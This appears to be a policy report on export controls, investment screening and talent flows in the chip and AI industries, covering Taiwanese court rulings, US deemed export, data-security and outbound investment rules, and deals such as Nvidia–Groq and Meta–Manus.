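In February 2026 the Taiwan High Court convicted the general manager of a Taiwanese company that designed chips for television set-top boxes. Its owner, the Cayman Islands company Availink, had set it up in 2015 to take over the staff, equipment and technology of a business Availink was buying from the Taiwanese chip company Sunplus. Officials had approved Availink as a foreign investor, and American and Hong Kong shareholders owned more than 88 percent of Availink. A lower court had acquitted the manager in 2025, mainly because of where the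 shares and money came from.

The High Court was more interested in how the company worked. It found that a sister company in Beijing controlled the Taiwanese one:

- The personnel and accounting staff reported to managers in Beijing.
- A finance manager there released the salaries.
- Beijing managers approved staff appraisals, leave and some business trips.
- Beijing's technical staff had the highest level of access to the computer systems.

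Witnesses disagreed about whether people in Beijing could still open the chip design files. The court decided this did not matter, because control over hiring, appraisals and spending was enough. It sentenced the manager to eight months in prison and allowed 20 days for an appeal.

The judgment applies well to AI firms, because a developer's real employer may be easier to identify from payroll and file permissions than from a share register. In a separate Hsinchu case, the court convicted four people of recruiting for China and found that some senior staff were hired only after Chinese offices approved them (Tsai and Chung, in *Four convicted over tech-talent poaching for China*).

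But the High Court's test could also apply to ordinary multinational companies, many of which manage their Taiwanese operations from a regional office in China. The defence gave Microsoft and Tesla as examples. The judges saw no evidence that these companies' Chinese subsidiaries controlled their Taiwanese ones, but said that managers could be liable if the Chinese subsidiaries did have control. The manager also said his company used a common, older manufacturing process, but the court replied that the law did not require the technology to be advanced.

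### Light sentences for recruiting, heavy ones for theft

Sentences for unapproved business have mostly been far below the three-year maximum. In April 2026, New Taipei District Court's *臺灣新北地方法院刑事簡易判決 115年度審簡字第68號* gave two defendants suspended terms of five and six months and ordered them to pay NT$280,000 and NT$300,000. A month earlier, Hsinchu District Court's *臺灣新竹地方法院刑事判決 114年度易字第964號* fined a company NT$2 million, about $64,000. The evidence against the company included health insurance records and records of its employees' foreign currency income, the kind of documents that Novosense allegedly avoided creating.

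These fines are small compared with what a design team costs. The maximum fine of NT$15 million is about 3 percent of what Canaan allegedly paid its Taiwanese operation. A criminal record may deter local managers more than the fine, but executives in China can direct an office without going to Taiwan. The finance chief in the OmniVision case was still wanted when prosecutors filed the charges.

Stealing secrets is a much more serious crime. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced a former employee of the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron to 10 years in prison over secrets from TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (AP, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, 2026). He had previously worked at TSMC, and the secrets concerned its advanced 2-nanometre process. The ruling was open to appeal (Taipei Times, 2026). In July prosecutors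 indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing technology to take to China, the first China-linked case under the rules on "national core" technology (Chen, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, 2026).

It makes sense that Taiwan punishes stealing a manufacturing process more severely than running an unregistered office, since the theft is worse. But a team that leaves every file behind can still take years of experience to a new employer, and the most serious charge its organisers risk for that alone is running an unregistered office.

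### US rules on sharing technology with foreign staff

The United States has no equivalent of Taiwan's ban. Its main rule on foreign employees is the deemed export rule, which covers technology that a company shows to them or explains in speech or writing. Officials treat the technology as going to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so they treat someone born in China who is now a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

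The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to people with refugee status or asylum there. It also exempts published information and most university research that the researchers intend to publish. A company can therefore discuss a published paper on training methods with any employee.

The Commerce Department also exempted deemed exports from its October 2022 controls on the technology behind powerful AI chips, and it kept the exemption when it tightened the controls in 2023. Unless another control covers the same technology, a Chinese engineer with a work visa can help design the 40-person firm's accelerator in California without a licence. The exemption lets American companies keep foreign designers, but it weakens the deemed export rule's protection against the loss of know-how.

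Sending the designs abroad is still an export. An engineer in California who designs a similarly powerful chip for an employer in Shanghai needs a licence to send the file there, even if she created it herself. This requirement is probably the strongest US control on remote chip teams. It restricts model developers much less, because most training code and advice about running a training job need no licence.

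### Limits on what Americans can do abroad

Some US rules apply to people even when they handle no American technology. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to provide certain kinds of support to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. "US persons" covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022 that at least 43 US citizens held senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. In 2023 the Commerce Department exempted most individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

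The rule is about factories, so it largely doesn't apply to an American who joins a Chinese design company without one. It could apply if the American sends designs to a factory that the rule covers. It is even less likely to apply to a model developer.

Separate rules require US persons to have a licence to support certain weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence, and they list "employment" as a form of support. In May 2025 the department warned that these rules could apply to training AI models for such uses. An American would need a licence to knowingly train a model for Chinese military intelligence, but normally not to train a commercial chatbot for a private Chinese company.

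### The Justice Department's data rule

A Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 treats jobs, service contracts and investments as different ways to get access to the same data. It protects large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, and some government-related data in any quantity, from six countries of concern, including China and Russia. A collection counts as large if it has, for example, genomic data on more than 100 people, biometric data on more than 1,000 or health data on more than 10,000.

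The rule bans some transactions, such as selling the data to a Chinese company. It allows vendor agreements, employment agreements and investments that are not passive if the American company meets federal security requirements. Suppose an American AI developer holds health records on 20,000 people. It must protect the records in the same way whether a Chinese company buys a stake with a board seat, a Chinese contractor maintains the database or the developer hires a database engineer who lives in Shanghai. The developer must also arrange yearly audits and keep records for 10 years so that officials can inspect them later.

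The rule classifies people mainly by where they live and whom they work for. A Chinese citizen who lives in California counts as a US person unless the department specifically names him. A Chinese citizen who lives in France is covered if he works for a Chinese company, but not because of his citizenship alone.

A similar rule for AI could cover anyone who gains access to model weights or chip design files through a job, a contract or an investment. A company can identify these files, encrypt them and keep them on a separate system. Know-how would be harder to cover. The data rule controls what an employee can learn from the new employer's systems, while the problem in Taiwan was what engineers already knew when they changed jobs. Security systems cannot stop engineers from using that knowledge, and a regulator could not count it as it counts health records.

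### Nvidia and Groq

On 24 December 2025 the AI chip start-up Groq announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia and that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia. Groq designs chips for inference, or running a trained model to answer users' requests. Ross had earlier helped create Google's AI chips. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still license its technology to others. Groq remained a separate company with a new chief executive and kept its cloud service.

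CNBC reported a price of $20 billion, almost three times Groq's valuation of $6.9 billion three months earlier. According to Axios, about 90 percent of Groq's staff were to join Nvidia, and its shareholders would receive payments based on the $20 billion figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees that Nvidia was not acquiring Groq as a company.

Both companies are American, so the deal raised no question for CFIUS, but it shows that a buyer can obtain much of a chip company's value without buying the company. Nvidia got the right to use Groq's designs and hired most of the people who could improve them. Groq kept its legal identity and existing customers, but it would have had to recruit a largely new team to design another generation of chips.

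### Would a foreign buyer need approval?

CFIUS has not publicly settled whether a foreign company that made the same deal would be acquiring a US business, though the committee may have done so privately.

The buyer could argue that it had only signed a licence and hired some people, and that neither is a takeover. It would own none of the start-up's shares, and the start-up would keep its brand, customers and patents. Treasury's example of a buyer that acquires only software supports this argument.

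CFIUS could reply that the parts make up a business when one buyer acquires them together. It could cite Treasury's example of a manufacturer that had stopped production, whose workers and know-how moved to the buyer with the assets. For a chip designer, the engineers and the right to use their designs matter more than physical assets. Payments to shareholders would also look much like a purchase price. If the parties had chosen the structure to avoid review, CFIUS could use its authority over transactions meant to evade it.

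In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, and licensed its models. That September, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the team and its know-how were enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger, but it cleared the deal. CFIUS does not have to follow a British competition decision, but the reasoning would fit CFIUS's own asset examples quite well.

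The committee would have a good case if a foreign buyer hired 36 of the firm's 40 employees, licensed all its technology and paid its shareholders. Its case would be much weaker if the buyer took a licence and hired five people. At some point between these two deals the buyer acquires a business, but the rules do not define that point. A careful buyer would probably file voluntarily.

### The cost of controlling people

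To close this gap completely, a government would have to review job changes, and most of the people it restricted would have done nothing wrong. Engineers change jobs to earn more, work on better projects or live near their families. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and the movement of engineers between companies is often given as one reason for Silicon Valley's success. Federal trade secrets law also bars courts from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what the person knows.

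Trade secrets law works better when an engineer takes documents than when he takes only his experience, because prosecutors can point to particular information. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors announced that they had indicted a former engineer at the memory chip maker Nanya, who allegedly filmed confidential information to help him get a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026)). In the United States, a former Google engineer, Ding Linwei, was convicted of stealing documents about the company's AI chips. The Wire China reported that a court acquitted him of the more serious charge of economic espionage.

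Rules based on nationality can also lead employers to discriminate. A company that is unsure whether it needs a deemed export licence may find it easier to reject every foreign applicant, including those the rule exempts. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export control checks had discriminated against some non-citizens with a legal right to work.

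The United States has a lot to lose if foreign engineers feel unwelcome. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. In a 2023 paper, Yu Xie and colleagues reported that 61 percent of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent surveyed at American universities had felt pressure to leave the country. The survey followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that critics accused of targeting Chinese scientists. The scientists surveyed may not be typical of engineers in industry, but a policy that pushed such people to leave would send know-how abroad faster than most recruiters could.

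Taiwan's approach avoids some of these drawbacks because it mainly punishes the organisers of hidden offices, so an engineer can still take a job in Shanghai. China has reportedly restricted individuals more directly, stopping the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

A narrower US rule could require notice when a company linked to a country of concern licenses an AI firm's technology and hires a large part of its technical staff within, say, a year. It would cover the deals closest to a takeover but not individual job changes. A buyer could still avoid the rule by hiring the team without a licence, but it would then have no legal right to use the firm's existing work. It could also spread the recruitment over several employers, as Chinese groups allegedly did in Taiwan, but that would be slower than taking the whole team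 at once.

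## Do outbound investment rules reach what inbound screening misses?

US rules on outbound investment cover new subsidiaries and joint ventures, which CFIUS often cannot review, but only when an American investor supports a business in or linked to China. Neither these rules nor CFIUS review covers a Chinese company that opens a chip laboratory in California. The outbound rules also don't cover licences, services or ordinary employment. An American chip company that is barred from buying shares in a Shanghai designer can still train the designer's engineers for a fee, if export controls allow it.

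### Who must comply

The current regulations, 31 CFR Part 850, apply to US persons, defined as in the export rules on Chinese chip factories. The term includes a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California and an American who has lived in Shanghai for 20 years.

Americans cannot avoid the rules by investing through a foreign company they control. A US parent must notify Treasury of the foreign company's deals as if they were its own, and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones. Dechert notes that US persons also may not knowingly direct a foreign company's deal that would be illegal for an American. An American partner at a Singapore fund would normally have to stay out of the decision on such a deal.

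The target must be a covered foreign person, meaning an entity tied to a country of concern and active in a listed technology. Under Part 850, the only country of concern is China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A company has the necessary tie if it is based in China or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. A parent company elsewhere can also count if a Chinese business of this kind accounts for most of its revenue, income or spending, even if the parent directs that business only by contract. The rule can therefore cover a Cayman Islands company at the top of a variable interest entity structure.

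Treasury proposed the main types of covered deal in June 2024 and kept them in the final rule, US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024):

- buying shares, or rights that may later become shares;
- making a loan that carries some of a shareholder's rights;
- setting up or expanding a business in China (greenfield investment and similar expansion);
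- forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner;
- putting money into certain foreign funds.

For the rules to apply, the investor must also know the relevant facts, but Treasury can treat investors as knowing whatever they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry".

### Bans and notices instead of reviews

Part 850 sorts covered deals by the target's technology. It bans investment in companies that design chips at or above the main performance level in the US export control list, and requires notice for companies that design lesser chips. For AI, it bans investment in a company that develops any of the following, according to Pillsbury's *prohibited and notifiable transactions*:

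- a system designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or one the company intends for such use;
- a system trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations;
- a system trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mainly on biological sequence data.

Deals involving smaller systems require notice if the systems were trained using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations or are for certain purposes, such as cyber security or controlling robots. A deal that would otherwise need only a notice is illegal if the target is on the Entity List or certain other US blacklists.

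The investor decides which category applies. Treasury does not approve the deal beforehand, and the investor can file the notice up to 30 days after closing. Treasury can ask questions about a notified deal, but it cannot stop one that falls outside the bans. Latham & Watkins' *US Treasury Dept Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* noted in 2024 that the draft rule contained no case-by-case review. An investor can, however, request a national interest exemption from a ban.

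Members of Congress have proposed controls on outbound investment since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The best-known bill, the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021, would have created a committee to review individual deals. A 2022 draft extended the review to sharing or licensing designs, technology and know-how, much like the clause that Congress had dropped from FIRRMA. Business groups objected to the bill's breadth, and it did not pass.

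Fixed categories have some advantages over case-by-case review by a committee. An investor can get an answer from its own lawyers before signing, and Treasury does not need staff to judge hundreds of harmless deals. But officials lose the flexibility that makes CFIUS useful. They cannot block an investment that falls outside the categories, even if the partners or their other agreements are worrying, and they need the national interest exemption to approve a banned investment on condition that the investor gives no technical help.

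### The compute threshold and DeepSeek-V3

The compute thresholds give a simple answer in many cases. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate counts only the parameters in use:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

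The result is about a third of the general threshold for a ban and 33 times the threshold for a notice. Unless another ban applied, an American investor could have bought a stake in a developer of this model and told Treasury afterwards. Training would have had to use about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many, to exceed the ban threshold.

An investor who used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and wrongly conclude that the rule banned the deal. The investor can check this against the roughly 2.66 million hours of chip time that DeepSeek reported for the main training run. At 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second, around a third of its advertised 16-bit speed. That rate is plausible for a large run, but 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would require several times the chip's maximum 16-bit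 speed.

DeepSeek published these numbers, but many start-ups do not publish theirs. An investor can ask for them before buying and get a written assurance from the company. The test is harder to apply before a laboratory has finished its first large training run, when an investor's money and contacts are likely to matter most.

V3 also shows that the ban's threshold is a weak measure of risk. It was among the strongest models with downloadable weights when it came out, yet it fell well below the threshold.

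### New subsidiaries, joint ventures and contracts

Suppose two private companies in Shanghai together do the same work as the 40-person firm. One designs the accelerator, which scores 6,400, above the main chip threshold of 4,800. The other trained the model, using 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Neither company is on a blacklist, and the model has no military or surveillance purpose. The table shows how Part 850 treats an American's dealings with each.

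| What the American does | Chip company | Model company |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares privately | Banned | Allowed with notice |
| Opens a rival laboratory in Shanghai to do the same work | Banned | Allowed with notice |
| Forms a joint venture with the company to do the same work | Banned | Allowed with notice |
| Licenses designs or code to the company for cash | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trains the company's engineers for a fee | Not covered | Not covered |
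| Takes a job there as an engineer | Not covered | Not covered |
| Buys ordinary shares after a stock market listing | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |

The second row shows the clearest contrast with CFIUS. Treasury does not count a foreign company's new laboratory in the United States as a takeover, but it treats an American company's new laboratory in China as an investment. The two rules have a consistent aim, because a greenfield project brings skills and spending to the country where it is built, and Treasury welcomes this in the United States but not in China.

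The outbound rules let an American company keep funding work that its Chinese subsidiary was already doing before January 2025, although expansion into a new listed activity may count as a covered deal. This exemption spares companies from abandoning staff they have employed for years, but it also leaves in place some of the laboratories through which American know-how is most likely to have reached Chinese engineers.

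Part 850 covers joint ventures wherever they are, even if the American partner contributes only technology. If the rule had applied in 2016, AMD would therefore probably have had to file a notice for its Chinese ventures. The rule probably would not have banned them, because their server chips fell below today's AI chip threshold.

The rules treat a licence without a joint venture differently. In August 2023 Treasury said it did not intend to cover intellectual property licences, provided they involved no covered investment and were not an attempt to evade the rules. It also planned to leave out university research collaborations, purchases of materials and several banking services. The final rule follows the same approach, and its list of covered deals does not include licences, technical services or employment.

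Whether outbound investment rules cover a licence can depend on how the licensee pays for it. If the Shanghai chip company pays with its own shares, the American licensor acquires equity and the ban applies. Paying with cash or ordinary royalties involves no outbound investment, so only export controls limit what the company's engineers can receive.

An American engineer can work for a Chinese AI company without notifying Treasury, and the final rule specifically exempts shares and options that an employee receives as pay. Treasury may have wanted to avoid treating every job offer as an investment. But the exemption lets a start-up give an American chip architect a larger stake than it could legally sell to an American fund.

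### The COINS Act and Treasury's proposal

On 18 December 2025 Congress gave the programme a permanent basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act extends it to supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and to more countries. JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela alongside China. The statutory text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, still covers shares, loans with shareholder-like rights and joint ventures, but not ordinary licences.

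Treasury published draft regulations on 22 October 2026. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then Part 850 stays in force, and the new rules would not apply to earlier deals, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

The largest change for model developers is that the draft would ban Americans from making a covered investment in a covered foreign person that develops any AI system. The draft calls such a system a "super intelligence" or SI system, following the Trump administration's new name for the technology. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments in China* (2026) calls this significantly more restrictive than the current mix of bans and notices. Every "allowed with notice" in the table above would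 become "banned".

According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because AI is changing too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models. The DeepSeek example supports that reasoning. A ban without thresholds also means that investors don't have to estimate how much compute a model's training will use, and it covers a new laboratory before its first large training run.

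The drawback of the proposed definition is its breadth. Rhodium says it includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Part 850, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already has a wide definition, which includes software, hardware and tools that operate even partly by using AI. This breadth matters less under the current rule because the compute thresholds and listed purposes exclude most ordinary products. Without them, a Chinese company that builds a fruit-sorting robot could fall under the same ban as one that trains a frontier model. British ministers faced the same choice between covering companies that make AI and companies that use it, and moved towards covering those that make it.

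The proposal would also change which companies count as Chinese. The COINS Act replaces the current financial test for foreign parents with a test of whether a covered foreign person owns at least half of a company. On its own, this change could exclude a parent company in Singapore that earns most of its money in China but has no Chinese majority owner. Treasury's draft would close much of that gap in two ways.

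First, according to Rhodium Group, a company would count if a Chinese person can run it through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise". Suppose an American fund wants to invest in a Singapore chip designer with no Chinese shareholders. The designer's largest customer, a company in Shenzhen, approves the designer's product plans and chooses its head of research. The fund would have to consider whether those rights allow the customer to run the designer.

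Second, a company's principal place of business could be where it mainly operates, whatever address it gives as its headquarters. Rhodium thinks Treasury wants to avoid repeating the difficulty it had justifying a review of the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore.

The words "by contract" help decide whether the target counts as Chinese, but the American must still make a covered investment in it, so a technology contract alone does not trigger the rule. If an American company licensed its training code to the Singapore designer and took no shares, the rule would not apply, whatever power the Shenzhen customer had over the designer.

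Treasury also wants to require American executives at foreign companies to notify it personally when they knowingly direct a deal that would need notice if an American made it. Rhodium expects this to complicate recusal and to strengthen complaints that the rules make American staff a liability. A European fund, for example, could reasonably prefer a German partner to an American one with the same experience.

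### About 100 notifications and one fine

The U.S. Department of the Treasury reports receiving about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors. That is fewer than 60 a year, compared with 347 filings to CFIUS in 2025. The number may be low because Americans have mostly stopped investing in Chinese chips and AI, because they are buying listed shares instead, or because some are not reporting.

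The US Treasury has announced one penalty under the outbound investment rules. It fined Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000 for failing to report that its Chinese fund had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Treasury imposed the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

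The deal closed on 19 April 2025, less than four months after the rules took effect. Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that officials found it through their own market monitoring. This is a good sign for detection, since such a small stake in a private company is easy to miss, but one case cannot show how many others Treasury has missed.

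Amidi's fine was more than twice the investment, which would have been legal if reported. The maximum fine for a civil violation is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Twice Amidi's investment was only $184,956, so the fixed sum applied. US Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* gives that sum as $368,136 before an increase in January 2025. Amidi therefore paid a little over half the maximum.

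The proposed rule would probably ban Amidi's investment in Noematrix. It would exempt deals of $50,000 or less and many purchases of listed shares (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*), but Amidi invested more than $50,000 and Noematrix was private.

Treasury may soon have more people looking for such deals. According to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025), the act authorises $150 million a year for two years, over three times CFIUS's budget of about $45 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Congress still has to provide the money. If it does, the outbound office could have the larger budget even though it receives a few dozen notices a year and CFIUS reviews hundreds of inbound filings.

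Treasury can also force an American investor to sell a stake acquired in a banned deal, but the Chinese company keeps whatever advice and introductions it has already received.

### Rules in Europe, Taiwan and China

The European Union has not gone as far as the United States. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their investors' deals outside the Union in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The review covers acquisitions, mergers, asset transfers, new subsidiaries, joint ventures and venture capital. The Commission asked member states to include deals since the start of 2021 and to report in full by 30 June 2026.

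The Commission wanted evidence before deciding whether Europe needed a binding rule. Its recommendation does not require companies to notify anyone or give governments new powers to block deals. But it covers transfers of assets, which could include selling chip designs even if the European seller takes no stake in the buyer. The American programme would leave that sale to export controls.

Britain has no separate outbound programme, but its power over assets can have a similar effect, as the Manchester veto showed.

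Taiwan's rules come closest to covering what the American ones omit. Article 35 of its act on relations with China requires Taiwanese companies and individuals to get approval for investment or "technical cooperation" in China. Technical cooperation includes licensing patents or supplying specialised technology to a Chinese partner. A Taiwanese chip designer may therefore need permission for a contract that an American competitor could sign without notifying the Treasury Department.

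Rules with wide coverage can still be weakly enforced. In 2022 a Chinese subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn bought an interest worth about $800 million in the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup without approval. Foxconn agreed to sell after Taiwanese officials objected, and the government fined it NT$10 million, around $330,000. That was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the investment, while Amidi's fine was 216 percent. A large company might accept a fine as small as Foxconn's if it could keep the investment.

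The American programme tries to keep money and expertise from helping Chinese companies, while China regulates outbound investment to supervise the capital, companies and technology that leave the country. Its 2026 regulation added to an older system run by several ministries.

Under measures that took effect in 2018, Chinese companies must register ordinary foreign projects with the planning authorities and get approval for sensitive ones. The measures cover setting up new foreign companies as well as purchases, and expressly include gaining control of a foreign business or its assets through an agreement. As written, this definition of investment is broader than the one in Part 850. But the original list of sensitive industries focused on fields such as weapons, news media and property, and did not name AI. Separate Chinese export rules apply to restricted technology.

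Rhodium describes Beijing as building up its outbound restrictions in parallel with Washington's, while the trade truce between them is already shaky. A Chinese AI start-up trying to move abroad to attract American investors could then face both sets of restrictions. Chinese officials may object to the move, and American officials may still treat the company as Chinese afterward.

### What American money brings

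China has plenty of money, so outbound rules would be hard to justify if American investors supplied nothing else. Treasury argues that they also bring intangible benefits, and its 2024 rule lists managerial help, a better reputation, access to talent and markets, and easier access to further finance. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can.

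American investors appear to have once had a large role in Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University (2023) counted 401 deals with American participation between 2015 and 2021, about 17 percent of all investments in Chinese AI companies. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised. These amounts overstate the American contribution because they include money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals. None of the figures measures how much advice the companies received or whether it helped them.

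One objection to outbound rules is that other investors will replace American ones. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work, and a Saudi fund backed the Chinese model developer Zhipu in 2024. The Chinese government has also set up large funds for chips and AI. Even in the years that Weinstein and Luong studied, about 83 percent of deals had no American investor.

Investors' experience is harder to replace than their cash, but outbound rules cannot remove it once Chinese investors have acquired it. In 2023 the American venture capital firm Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese business, now called HongShan. The Chinese partners had learned much of the trade inside an American firm, and they kept their skills and many of their contacts.

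In *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) did not expect the COINS Act to greatly affect American investment flows, but they were writing in January, before Treasury proposed the flat AI ban. Even a large fall in American investment would not prove that Chinese AI companies had lost much, because the investors who replaced the Americans might be just as useful to them.

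The objection is strongest for an established company that state funds and foreign investors already want to support, and weaker for a new company that needs an investor's help to find its first foreign customers or persuade an experienced engineer to join. State funds may also favour companies that serve official plans over ones with unusual ideas. The ban probably harms young companies to some extent, but there is too little public evidence to say how much.

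Treasury worries most about advice, contacts and reputation, but its rule applies only when an American makes a covered investment. Under the proposed ban, an American could not put $100,000 into a private Shanghai AI start-up, even if she never spoke to its founders. She could still advise them every week for a fee and introduce them to engineers she knows in California, as long as she took no shares.

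## What did the Meta and Manus case show?

In April 2026 China ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI company it had bought four months earlier. Manus was based in Singapore by then, but its founders had built the business in China. Meta complied, and Manus became independent again. The public record does not show whether Meta kept any of Manus's code. Staff at both companies also kept the knowledge they had gained from each other during the roughly five months Meta owned Manus.

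Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out a task in many steps, such as researching a market or ranking job applicants. The agent divides the task and passes the parts to other companies' language models, most of them Western. Meta was therefore buying code, customers and experienced engineers more than model weights.

### From Beijing to Singapore

The company behind Manus is Butterfly Effect. Its Beijing entity was founded in April 2022, and engineers there developed the early version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. A Singapore entity followed around 2023, and the press has also reported a Cayman Islands holding company. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of the Beijing entity in early 2025.

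Manus released its agent in March 2025. Within about two months, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. In May, the news site Semafor reported that the US Treasury had asked Benchmark about the deal under its new outbound investment rules. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly cleared the investment, partly because Manus did not train its own models. Treasury has not announced a result.

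In summer 2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. It also cut jobs in China, deleted its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese users from its website, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

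US outbound investment rules, which are meant to keep American money and advice out of Chinese AI, probably encouraged the team's move out of China. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains that US investors worried about these rules often make Chinese start-ups move key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers. Some contracts also require a company to buy back the investor's shares if regulators object. Whether Benchmark's contract had such terms is not public.

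### Meta's purchase and the Chinese order

Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but most reports put it at about $2 billion and Axios at up to $2.5 billion. Meta planned to use Manus's technology in its consumer and business products, and said it would wind down Manus's remaining business in China.

On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border acquisitions. It has not announced that Manus broke any of these rules.

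In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. Other reports described this as a restriction on two co-founders, but the *Journal* called it guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

The order came on 27 April from the office that runs foreign investment security reviews at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency. It prohibited the investment and told the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. China had never before used its security review rules to undo a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of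 Manus* (2026).

### China's inbound security review

The rules are the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. Kenneth Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that foreign investors must file before they make either of two kinds of investment:

- any investment in military-related industries or near military sites;
- an investment that gives them actual control of a business in another important field, such as key technologies or important information technology and internet services.

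Under China's measures, an investor has control if it owns more than half of a company's shares or can otherwise materially influence its business decisions, staff, finances or technology. The measures expressly cover greenfield investment and include a general category for investments made "through other means". On paper, China can therefore review a foreign company's new AI laboratory, which CFIUS usually cannot do.

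Officials have 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review. They can extend the special review. They can clear the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. Investors cannot appeal against the decision or challenge it in court, whereas Hikvision could ask a Canadian judge to suspend the order against it.

A Chinese lawyer, Shen Ziying, told an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that Meta and Manus should have filed but had not, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", as reported in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Both claims depend on whether buying a Singapore company could count as a foreign investment in China, because otherwise Meta had nothing to file.

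### How could a Singapore company's sale be an investment in China?

The measures cover direct and indirect investment within China. Meta is American, Manus was registered in Singapore, and its sellers included foreign funds. The order does not explain why the deal counted as an investment in China, so every explanation comes from lawyers, analysts or state media.

The simplest explanation is that Manus still had a Chinese subsidiary, which Meta acquired indirectly when it bought the parent. CFIUS uses similar reasoning when one foreign company buys another that owns an American business. But Morgan Lewis writes that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company, while a lawyer quoted by CCTV said that it still existed and handled minor operations. Meta's promise to wind down the remaining Chinese business suggests that Manus still had some operations there. Even so, a small office with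 no important technology would be a weak justification for undoing the whole purchase.

Another explanation is that the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta count as one transaction. On this view, Manus moved its staff and technology out of China and then sold them, so Meta in effect bought a Chinese business. Several lawyers think the order's wording supports this view, because it refers to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company.

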